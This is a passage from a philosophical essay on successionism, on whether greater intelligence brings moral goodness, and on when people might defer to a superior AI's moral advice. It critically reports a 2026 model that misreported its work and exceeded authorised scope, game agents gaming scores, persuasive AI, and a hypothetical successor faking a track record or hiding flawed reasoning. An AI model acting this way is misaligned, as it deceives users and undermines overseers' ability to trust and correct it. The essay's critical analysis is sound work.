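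Successionism relieves this conflict by turning the feared outcome into the goal. It makes the builder a hero, puts him on the winning side and promises a good future. Kulveit argues that people can assemble it from familiar ideas and feelings, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against racism, and parents' love for their children. He adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas themselves. He admits that successionism is one of the less common ways to settle the conflict. A builder can also tell himself that the risk is small or that someone worse would otherwise get there first.

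Kulveit's and Orwell's accounts both include the wish to be on the winning side, but Kulveit's doesn't require anyone to be in awe of power. An engineer could come to favour succession out of guilt while finding the machines dull. Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people socially close to the development of human-level AI, and to grow as that development nears. If so, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than among equally well-informed people outside them. He reports no survey of this, and even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because people who already like the idea of succession may be more willing to work at those companies.

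Even if Kulveit is right about what leads people to successionism, it could still be true. If a mother believes that her son didn't commit a burglary because she couldn't bear it if he had, her belief is almost no evidence of his innocence. But he may still be innocent, and if he has an alibi, somebody has to check it. Similarly, if people would have come to favour succession whether or not it was a good idea, their numbers and sincerity are no evidence for it, but their arguments have to be judged separately. Derek Shiller's case for artificial replacement is no weaker if some of its readers find it soothing, and a critic still has to find the premise that fails. Larry Page's slogan is more affected, because it has little support apart from the confidence of the people who repeat it.

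A commenter on Kulveit's essay complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. His essay also ends with direct objections to successionism, including that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would mainly have to come about through force or trickery.

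The commenter's point applies to opponents of succession more generally. People who think that humanity must stay in charge also have motives, including the fear of death and the pleasure of belonging to the most important species on the planet. Anyone who dismissed successionism because it comforts engineers would have to be equally suspicious of the belief that humanity must stay in charge, because it flatters nearly everyone.

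## Whether greater intelligence brings greater goodness

Someone who wants humans to defer to a successor can accept that capability and goodness are different things and still expect to find them together, just as height and weight are different but taller people tend to weigh more. Successionists who attended the New York symposium believe that AIs could become humanity's moral superiors, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a version of Vox's report. If intelligence reliably brought goodness, a successor's intelligence would be good evidence that people could trust it. The example of the cruel surgeon doesn't rule this out, because a link that often fails among humans might still hold for minds far beyond them.

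### From moral truth to a moral machine

The best-known argument for such a link runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A being far more intelligent than humans would discover them.
3. Anyone who recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. So a being far more intelligent than humans would be moved to act morally.

The argument starts from moral realism. Realists think that slavery was wrong even in places where everybody approved of it, much as the Earth was round when people thought it was flat. The third premise is a strong version of motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements carry motivation with them. Suppose a man finds a wallet, says he ought to return it, and feels no inclination to. An internalist would say that he doesn't really think he ought to return it. An externalist would say that he may well think so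 and not care.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, attributes a version of this argument to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Dung also reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The argument needs both views, but given these percentages, as few as 7% of the specialists could hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. That would make sense, because if moral truths are facts like the distance to the Moon, it is puzzling that merely knowing one would make anybody want anything.

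Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. They think that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but that other motives can override the moral one. A smoker who sincerely believes she ought to stop may feel some pull and light another cigarette anyway. Similarly, a successor might feel a faint pull towards sparing humans and a much stronger one towards something else.

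Intelligence might also lead to good behaviour in other ways. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three reasons a highly intelligent AI might treat people well: doing so might serve its own interests, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is likely to be enough unless the AI's makers deliberately bring it about. The first reason wouldn't apply to a successor that, like Smith's princes, didn't need the good opinion of others.

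### Petersen on goals that have to be learned

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends the link between intelligence and goodness without relying on moral realism or internalism. He plays devil's advocate against fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and tries to use only claims that Bostrom already accepts. Bostrom's famous example is a machine whose final goal, the thing it seeks for its own sake, is to maximise the number of paperclips. It turns humans into paperclips along with everything else, without any malice towards them.

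Petersen asks whether this machine would count staples as paperclips, or clips too small or flimsy to hold paper, or ordinary clips that nobody can ever use because the machine is turning all the paper and people into more clips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less threatening. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but Petersen argues that they could never settle them all. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it wouldn't help, because the machine would still have to determine which features of the sample to copy. He concludes that a machine with a goal of any real complexity has to learn what its goal is.

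It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. People learn whether a method is good by checking whether it serves their aim, but if a machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen suggests that the machine can aim at coherence, a good fit among all its beliefs and desires, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to count as a goal itself. Humans seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, most readers think he has improved, not merely changed.

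Petersen admits that coherence alone isn't ethics, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen begins with how agents relate to their own future selves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Sharon Street calls such a person Hortense and imagines her booking a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her there. Petersen infers from this conflict between her present and future selves that a coherent agent needs goals that its future selves will share.

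Computer programs can copy themselves and split or swap memories, so there may be no fact about whether a later program is the same agent or a descendant. Petersen says that a continuing goal unites a program with its future selves. He adds that the program is connected to its human designers in the same way, because they directed it towards their goals just as it directs its later versions towards its own. To work out its own goal, the machine will therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips. Its designer may have wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply shop, but she also inherited goals from other people, and the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It will end up seeking coherence among the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning.

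The backward step is probably the weakest. Finding out what one's makers wanted is different from wanting it. A butcher's daughter may know what her parents raised her to do and still become a vegetarian without being incoherent. Copying blurs the lines only between programs that already share a goal, so it gives a program no reason to treat a stranger's goals as its own. And a machine that surveyed everybody's goals could make its own plans coherent by ignoring most of them, as Caligula presumably does.

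Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, because his argument needs several claims to be true together. His summary lists six, five that he finds in Bostrom and one that he adds. If they were independent and equally likely, each would have to be about 82% likely to give a combined chance of 30%. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in full, such as maximising clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. If a superintelligence could have a goal like that, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

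Even if he is right, his argument gives little support for deferring to such a machine. It becomes ethical by working out what humans and other creatures want and respecting it, so the machine would be deferring to them.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard defence. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A brilliant mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and its skill at planning would help it do that just as it would help another mind cure malaria.

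He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks people underestimate the range of possible goals because all the minds they know well are human. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same structure.

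The thesis matters more for some successors than for others. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, and a member of a social species might also be loyal to its group. A computer copy of a human brain might keep human motives even after someone made it far more intelligent, though Bostrom warns that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. An artificial mind built from scratch need not have any of these motives.

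The thesis draws on David Hume's idea that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A man who believes that his house is on fire runs outside because he also wants to live. If Hume was right, someone who lacked a suitable desire could believe a moral truth and not be moved by it, so the argument's third premise would be false. Some of Hume's followers keep the link between moral judgement and motivation by treating moral judgements as expressions of desire rather than beliefs about independent facts. But then they give up the kind of moral truth that the argument's first premise requires.

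Philosophers who follow Kant take the other side. According to the Oxford University Press blog essay *What might superintelligences value?*, they think that gaining knowledge should change what a rational being wants, and that the desires of all rational beings will ultimately converge. This may be too simple a reading of Kant, who thought that duty can require people to act against their desires. But the essay points out that even if the desires of rational beings do converge, a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wanted without being rational in the Kantian sense.

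Bostrom doesn't need to settle the dispute. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, he argues, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent mind might never acquire them. A mind might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs and desires. He allows that objective moral facts might exist and move anyone who fully comprehends them, but replies that a mind could be perfect at planning and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend them fully. In that case he rejects only the second of the three premises, that intelligence is enough to discover moral truths.

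Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that Bostrom's idea of intelligence is too narrow. Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a being that surpassed humans at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same, and to see that making paperclips doesn't justify using up a planet. The objection is fair if "intelligence" means everything that people admire in a good mind. But successionists usually expect machines to take over because they will be better at gaining resources and power. That is intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and a successor could take over the Earth without any other kind.

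Bostrom also thinks a mind that could reconsider its goals would usually have a reason not to change them. If the sand-counter started to care about justice instead, it would count less sand, and counting sand is all it cares about when it makes the choice. He mentions exceptions, such as a mind that adopts a new goal to make its promises credible, or one that already wants to become compassionate.

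The thesis concerns only what is possible, so a defender of deference could admit that a wicked superintelligence is possible and still think that most would be good. Bostrom says an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but whether that is true depends on how people build AI.

### Moral skill without moral motives

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that highly intelligent machines might usually turn out to be good, because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He draws partly on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers would find it hard to remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent machine without damaging the rest of its mind. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be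 moral.

Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and always know what it ought to do, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to act on that knowledge. Dung compares a machine's final goal to a basic drive such as the need for oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. People do sometimes revise their deepest goals, but he adds that AIs may differ from humans in this.

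Dung's reply to Railton may be too quick. If learning about the world requires a mind to care how others fare, not just notice it, then the machine would acquire some of that motivation along with the skill. Dung says that a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that certain abilities require certain goals. Railton's suggestion could be developed into an argument for this, but it would need evidence from minds that differ from typical human minds much more than psychopaths' minds do.

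Dung's answer to the argument from moral truth is more convincing. For the sake of argument, he grants that there are moral truths and that internalism is true, meaning that a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it. But he points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict what learning ethics will cause anyone to do. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a professor exists, but would deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to do what he recommends, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call right.

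If a machine says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting". Similarly, defining a true friend as someone who is loyal doesn't make anyone more loyal.

The argument uses "recognising a moral truth" in two senses. Intelligence may well enable a being to give the right answers, but internalism applies only to judgements that already include motivation, and the argument gives no reason to think that intelligence produces such judgements. A realist could reply that anyone who really understood another creature's pain, and didn't just know the correct sentences about it, would want to relieve it. But a torturer also needs to understand his victim's pain, and he uses that understanding to make it worse.

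### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now well known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but in 1996 he thought its intelligence would make it good. That November, in the mailing-list post *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he announced a web page urging people to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He meant the point at which minds smarter than humans transform the world beyond human understanding. Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he replied to a critic on the same list and explained why he expected these minds, which he called Powers, to be ethical.

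Yudkowsky began with the example of someone who crosses a room to get a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop it itching. If there is already a tissue beside him, crossing the room is pointless, so it is useful for a mind to question its goals. Yudkowsky reasoned that a Power would question all of its goals and form the idea of one that needs no further goal to justify it, which he called the Meaning of Life. He thought this goal would be the same for everyone, and that the Power would be ethical as long as this goal could override the ones it started with. He therefore thought that building fixed rules into AIs could backfire badly.

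Yudkowsky held that if a superintelligence ever decided to destroy humanity, it would be right to do so, and he would have no ethical objection. He reasoned that if human lives had objective meaning, a superintelligence would know it and let people live. He wrote that if they had none, he didn't care, "ethically speaking", whether humans got "ground up for spare atoms". He believed that human lives did have meaning.

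The argument has two gaps. The chain of reasons might end in desires that nobody can justify, like the wish to stop itching, rather than in a goal that justifies itself. Even if there were such a goal, a Power would have to care about it more than about its original goals. Yudkowsky mentioned this condition but concluded that the Powers would be ethical without showing that they would meet it.

In 1996, Yudkowsky expected a mind to question its original goals until it found better ones. But a mind has to judge a new goal by some standard, and its original goals may be the only standard it has at first. By 2001, his *Creating Friendly AI* treated benevolence as something for people to design. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and describes an argument that is almost the reverse of his 1996 view, that minds able to modify themselves precisely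 will tend to keep the motives they started with.

Yudkowsky described his mistake in a series of essays on the website LessWrong. In one of them, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that his parents used to tell him experience mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this for denial. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". He now thinks his delight in intelligence led him to believe other flattering things about it, including that a superintelligence could surely travel faster than light.

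The example of the chimpanzee shows that some moral thinking requires intelligence, but not that more intelligence makes anyone more moral. Similarly, a poet has to be able to spell, but being the best speller doesn't make someone the best poet. His childhood explains why the mistake appealed to him, but we know it was a mistake because of the gaps in his argument.

People who hope that a superintelligence will discover moral truth often assume that this truth will be favorable to humans. According to Oxford University Press's essay, this is unjustified, because a superintelligence might discover some cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. It might start out friendly and later set humans aside with regret. Dung notes that if humanity's extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. But intelligent people can convince themselves that something terrible is right,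 so a superintelligence's belief that extinction was good would not be enough to establish that it was.

### Intelligence and decency among humans

History offers some evidence about whether clever people are better people. In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung gives Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

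The opposition of many great scientists to Hitler is weak evidence that intelligence brings goodness, because many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and so had reason to oppose him regardless of their intelligence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are also clearer exceptions than Heisenberg, who worked on the German nuclear programme but never joined the Nazi party. Lenard and Stark both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler years before he took power, and campaigned against what they called "Jewish physics".

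The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Almost all scored well above the average of 100. Hermann Göring scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of its Jews to be murdered, scored 141. The scores show that a highly intelligent person can take part in atrocities. They don't suggest that intelligence makes people wicked, because these men had risen to the top of a large organisation, which usually takes ability.

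Studies of crime give better support to the view that intelligence brings goodness. On average, convicted criminals score somewhat lower than other people on intelligence tests. The difference may exist partly because cleverer criminals avoid getting caught, and because people who did well at school have more to lose by stealing. Even if some of it reflects a real link between intelligence and decency, we couldn't infer much from it about artificial minds. Most humans start with some sympathy for others and some wish for their good opinion, and intelligence may help them act on those feelings more consistently. It couldn't help a machine in this way if the machine started without such feelings.

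### Evidence from AI systems

AI systems can show whether skill and goals can vary independently in minds that didn't evolve. Dung points out that engineers train most advanced systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score as high as possible on a measure the engineers choose. The same methods can make a system excellent at maximising almost any score, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have become highly skilled at collecting points by going round in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended.

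A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) imagines engineers teaching an AI to value happy people by showing it pictures of them smiling. At first the AI makes people smile, and all seems well. Once it is clever enough, it covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. In this story, greater intelligence makes the AI better at pursuing its goal but doesn't correct the goal.

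Game-playing systems have narrow abilities, so a case from 2026 is more relevant. OpenAI had planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with less human help. At the end of September it shelved the release because the model had not met the company's standards for safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

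According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up partway through, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. So the new version was more capable than the last but behaved worse in some important ways.

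These changes may be connected. A model that persists through obstacles may finish more tasks, but it may also exceed its permitted scope more often. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within that scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If persistence explains both changes, part of what made the model more capable also made it harder to trust. But OpenAI was still investigating the cause, and persistence wouldn't explain why the model misreported its work.

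"Good conduct" in these tests mostly meant following a user's instructions and reporting honestly. That differs from moral goodness, since a good employee sometimes disobeys, such as when an order would hurt someone. But nobody has suggested that the model overstepped its limits for such a reason, and misleading people about one's work is usually bad conduct whatever the motive. The evidence also comes from one company's tests of one model, and other models may improve in both ability and conduct, since developers train them for both. The case shows that greater capability doesn't guarantee better conduct, but it doesn't show that greater capability usually makes conduct worse.

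It is even harder to infer anything about a superintelligence from this. Engineers might build one by methods that don't exist yet, and Dung leaves open whether training on any arbitrary score could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If it couldn't, great ability might limit the goals a system can have. It is also unclear whether a system like GPT-6.1 Astra makes moral judgements. Such models can explain quite well why deceiving people is wrong, but an internalist could say that they only repeat what humans have written about it.

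A defender of deference could also reply that today's systems are not intelligent enough, and that moral insight will come at some higher level. That could be true, but nobody has observed such a level, and the defender would need a reason to expect it other than the intelligence itself. An AI's continued improvement at mathematics or programming is no evidence that it is getting close to that level.

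## When to trust a superior mind about right and wrong

Like the cruel surgeon, a successor might be an excellent judge of right and wrong, whether or not it acted on its judgements. If it told people that they ought to stop eating meat, or that humanity ought to step aside, they would have to decide whether to take its word. Taking someone's word requires less of people than obedience does, and they do it every day with doctors and mechanics.

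### Why taking someone's word about morals seems odd

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but if she takes the friend's word on whether eating them is wrong, without hearing any reasons, many people feel that she should have made up her own mind. Hills calls a moral statement given without reasons *pure moral testimony*. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci 2019) begins with a similar case from the philosopher Robert Howell, who imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any ethical question a user types in. Howell felt that there was something wrong with using it.

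Sarah McGrath turned this unease into a puzzle for moral realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out her argument like this:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts, who are better placed than others to discover the moral facts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Deferring about morals does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

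In one of the paper's examples, John slaps a colleague for interpreting his question uncharitably at a seminar. His only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible in this situation. Nobody would have thought it strange if he had relied on her for the location of a city in Estonia.

McGrath allows for exceptions. A teacher who is angry with a disruptive student may fear marking the student's essay too harshly, and can reasonably ask a colleague what grade it deserves. Her puzzle concerns cases in which both people know the same ordinary facts and are equally able to think straight. The paper uses this restriction to explain the suspicion. John and Stephanie are equals, and it is odd to abandon one's own view for an equal's.

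If that explanation is right, it strengthens the case for trusting a successor, which would not be anyone's equal. People deciding whether humanity should step aside might also be like the angry teacher, because their own interests could bias their judgement. So deferring to a far greater mind could be less odd than deferring to Stephanie, provided it was better at moral questions.

Hills first defended a different explanation in 2009. She thinks people should aim at moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and work out from the reasons that the act is wrong. She can do the same for similar cases she hasn't met. Hearing "it is wrong to eat animals" doesn't give anyone these abilities, just as hearing a description of swimming doesn't teach anyone to swim. Hills adds that an action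 has moral worth only if someone does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right has acted rightly, but he hasn't responded to what makes cheating customers wrong.

Hills's view suggests asking a successor for explanations. If people could follow them, they would gain understanding and wouldn't need to defer; otherwise they would have only its word. Hills accepts that taking someone's word is sometimes best. She compares a person with poor moral understanding to someone who can't stop after one glass of wine. The drinker shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who has one glass, and the person with poor moral understanding may do better to find someone who can tell him what to do. A successionist could say that every human is in that position compared with the successor.

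David Enoch went further in *A defense of moral deference* (2014), arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong, and so must sometimes defer to a moral expert. Suppose a defence minister has to decide whether to bomb a bridge that civilians use. She thinks the attack is justified, but an adviser who has usually been right when they disagreed thinks it isn't. If she relies on her own judgement because she wants the decision to be fully hers, the people on the bridge bear the risk.

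Enoch still thinks that moral deference is "fishy", and *Moral Deference*, a summary of his argument, traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgements. Someone who spares an animal only because an expert called killing it wrong may not be moved by the animal's pain, as a good person would be. This is a defect in him, but a small one compared with the harm he might do by ignoring the expert.

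Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to. Howell (2014) points out in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that deferring could be less than ideal and still be what people should do in almost every case, because they risk acting wrongly if they don't. When a mistake would harm other people, Enoch's argument seems stronger. But it applies only if the minister has found someone who judges better than she does. If she defers to an adviser who judges worse, she puts the people on the bridge in greater danger.

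Covaci argues that repeated deference is also bad, to some extent, because it replaces practical deliberation, and the ability to think through what to do weakens when people don't use it. Asking a successor about every case for thirty years could therefore do much more harm than asking a friend about one hard case. People who had stopped thinking about morality would also be less likely to notice if their adviser went wrong.

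### Following the argument

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how a man who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their past record, assessments of their expertise (including formal qualifications), and the agreement of other experts.

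McGrath thinks moral experts are especially hard to check. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but no comparable event reveals whether a moral adviser was right. People can compare the adviser's answers with their own moral views, but those views may be what is in dispute. Sherman argues in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014) that McGrath's arguments imply people should be fairly worried when many others reject their moral views. Hills replies that people don't need an expert who is right about everything, only someone with the experience and good judgement to be right about the question at hand. This reply helps more with human advisers, whose lives and experience people can learn about, than with a successor whose experience nobody shares.

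Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if novices can tell too. Experts' arguments are usually full of esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom check them directly. Moral arguments may be easier to check. Many start from claims that anyone can assess, such as that it is wrong to hurt someone for fun, and a successor could go through its argument one step at a time. But an unsound step in a long argument can go unnoticed, and a mind that reasons much better than its audience could hide one deliberately.

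A novice who can't assess the arguments can still watch how each side argues. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He is much more doubtful that quick, smooth answers show knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A successor would probably win a debate with any human whichever side it took, so its victory would be weak evidence that its side was right. One could test this by asking it to argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion. If it convinced people both times, they would have very little reason to trust either conclusion just because it had convinced them.

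### Advice that people find convincing

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans before asking for their own judgement about such a case. People's judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Four in five said that they would have reached the same judgement without it. Newer systems may give steadier advice, but the experiment mainly shows that the advice influenced readers more than they realised.

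In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked the AI model GPT-4o to answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But the researchers had no separate way to measure whether advice was correct, so the ratings show which answers people preferred, not whether the model was wiser than Appiah or only better at writing what people like to read.

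AI systems have also become very good at persuasion. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. The same skill that raises money for a good charity would also work for a bad one.

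In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate, which is evidence against treating a system's persuasiveness as a reason to believe it. Moral conclusions are harder to check than the facts a model cites about politics, so people might take longer to notice that a moral adviser had become more convincing and less reliable.

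### Agreement, interests and track records

A successor might say that all the other superior minds agree with it. Goldman explains when agreement of this kind should count. Suppose an adviser X believes some claim H. How strongly this supports H depends on how much more likely X is to believe it if it is true than if it is false:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second adviser Y agrees, the novice should multiply this by a similar ratio for Y, which takes into account that X already believes H:

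P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X does, both of these probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to copy a mistake as a truth. A guru with a thousand such followers therefore gives a novice no more evidence than the guru alone.

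Agreement among a million copies of one artificial mind would add no more evidence than agreement among followers who believe whatever their guru says. The same might be true of different models whose makers trained them on the same texts by the same methods. Agreement would be stronger evidence if an artificial mind and an alien one that had never been in contact reached the same surprising moral conclusion. Goldman doesn't require advisers to be completely independent, though. A second adviser's agreement also counts as evidence if that adviser has looked for flaws in the first one's reasons and would probably have found any that existed. Qualifications raise the same problem as agreement, because another superior mind would have to award them, and people would first need some reason to trust that mind.

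A novice deciding whether to trust an expert can often find out what the expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A successor that told humans to step aside would stand to gain the planet, which is a reason to discount its advice, just as humans' interest in staying is a reason to discount their own view. If it advised people to switch it off, that advice would deserve more weight. But this assumes that humans know what the successor wants, which may be hard to work out with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

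Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices don't. So must engineers who land a spacecraft on the Moon, since they could hardly have guessed the right steps from all the possible ones.

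No observation will settle whether humanity ought to have stepped aside, but people can partly test a successor's moral judgment. Many moral claims depend on predictions, such as whether a policy will cause a famine, and people can check those. Sometimes people also come to accept a moral claim that they once rejected. Someone who condemned slavery in 1700, when few Europeans did, now looks like an unusually good judge. But a very persuasive successor could create this kind of record for itself by predicting that people would come to accept its view and then persuading them to.

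### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented. A man hears an adviser far cleverer than any human say that humans should step aside, and he wants to know how far to believe it. He starts with these assumptions:

- There is a 5% chance that the claim is true.
- There is a 70% chance that the adviser is sound, in which case it makes the claim if it is true and never otherwise.
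- There is a 30% chance that the adviser is unsound, in which case it makes the claim nine times in ten, whether or not it is true.
- Whether the adviser is sound has no connection with whether the claim is true.

The chance that the adviser is sound and makes the claim is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the chance that he is unsound and makes it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, for a total of 0.305. The claim is always true when a sound adviser makes it and true 5% of the time when an unsound one does, so the chance that the claim is both made and true is 0.035 + 0.0135 = 0.0485. Once the listener has heard the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.0485 ÷ 0.305, or about 16%, and the probability that the adviser is sound is 0.035 ÷ 0.305, or about 11%.

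The advice has made the claim about three times as likely, but the claim is still probably false. The man trusted the adviser at first and now mostly distrusts it. This is less strange than it sounds, since a woman would react in much the same way if her trusted accountant advised her to sign her house over to him.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability of 5%, which a successionist may think is far too low. If the man had started at 50%, the same advice would have raised his probability for the claim to about 78%. If he starts at 5%, he would have to be about 94% sure beforehand that the adviser was sound for its advice to make the claim more likely true than false.

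A good record can give him that confidence. Suppose the adviser has answered ten hard questions whose answers people could check later, and got them all right, as a sound adviser always would. How much this proves depends on how well an unsound adviser would have done.

| Chance that an unsound adviser gets each question right | Confidence in the adviser after ten right answers | Probability of the claim after hearing it |
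|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 90% | 87% | 31% |
| 100% | 70% | 16% |

In the first row, an unsound adviser could only guess, so ten right answers make it almost certain that the adviser is sound, and the man should believe even a claim he found very unlikely. The last row describes an adviser that is reliable about everything people can check and unsound about the rest, so its perfect record should not change how much he trusts it on the rest. A successor that wanted the Earth for itself would have good reason to behave like this, and an honest one with a blind spot about its own importance might behave the same way. To learn more from a record, people would need to test the adviser on moral questions, preferably ones where a wrong answer would benefit the adviser and people could detect the error.

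### Ants judging humans

Testing an adviser also requires people to understand what they are testing. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans serving ants as an analogy for a superintelligent AI serving humans. He mainly asks whether the weaker party could give sensible instructions, but his examples also bear on whether it could judge the stronger one.

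Conitzer writes the examples as the memoirs of humans who serve ants in different ways. In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because serving the ants never led them to study medicine. In the second, humans have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms. They release the anteaters beside the colonies and then spear them, usually in time. The ants don't know about the farms and couldn't understand the concept if someone explained it. An ant that judged humans by how many anteaters they killed would think their record was superb.

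In a later memoir, a Council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. He adds that if the Council settled on maximising ants' pleasure minus their pain, that would reflect its own view of what was good for them more than what the ants wanted.

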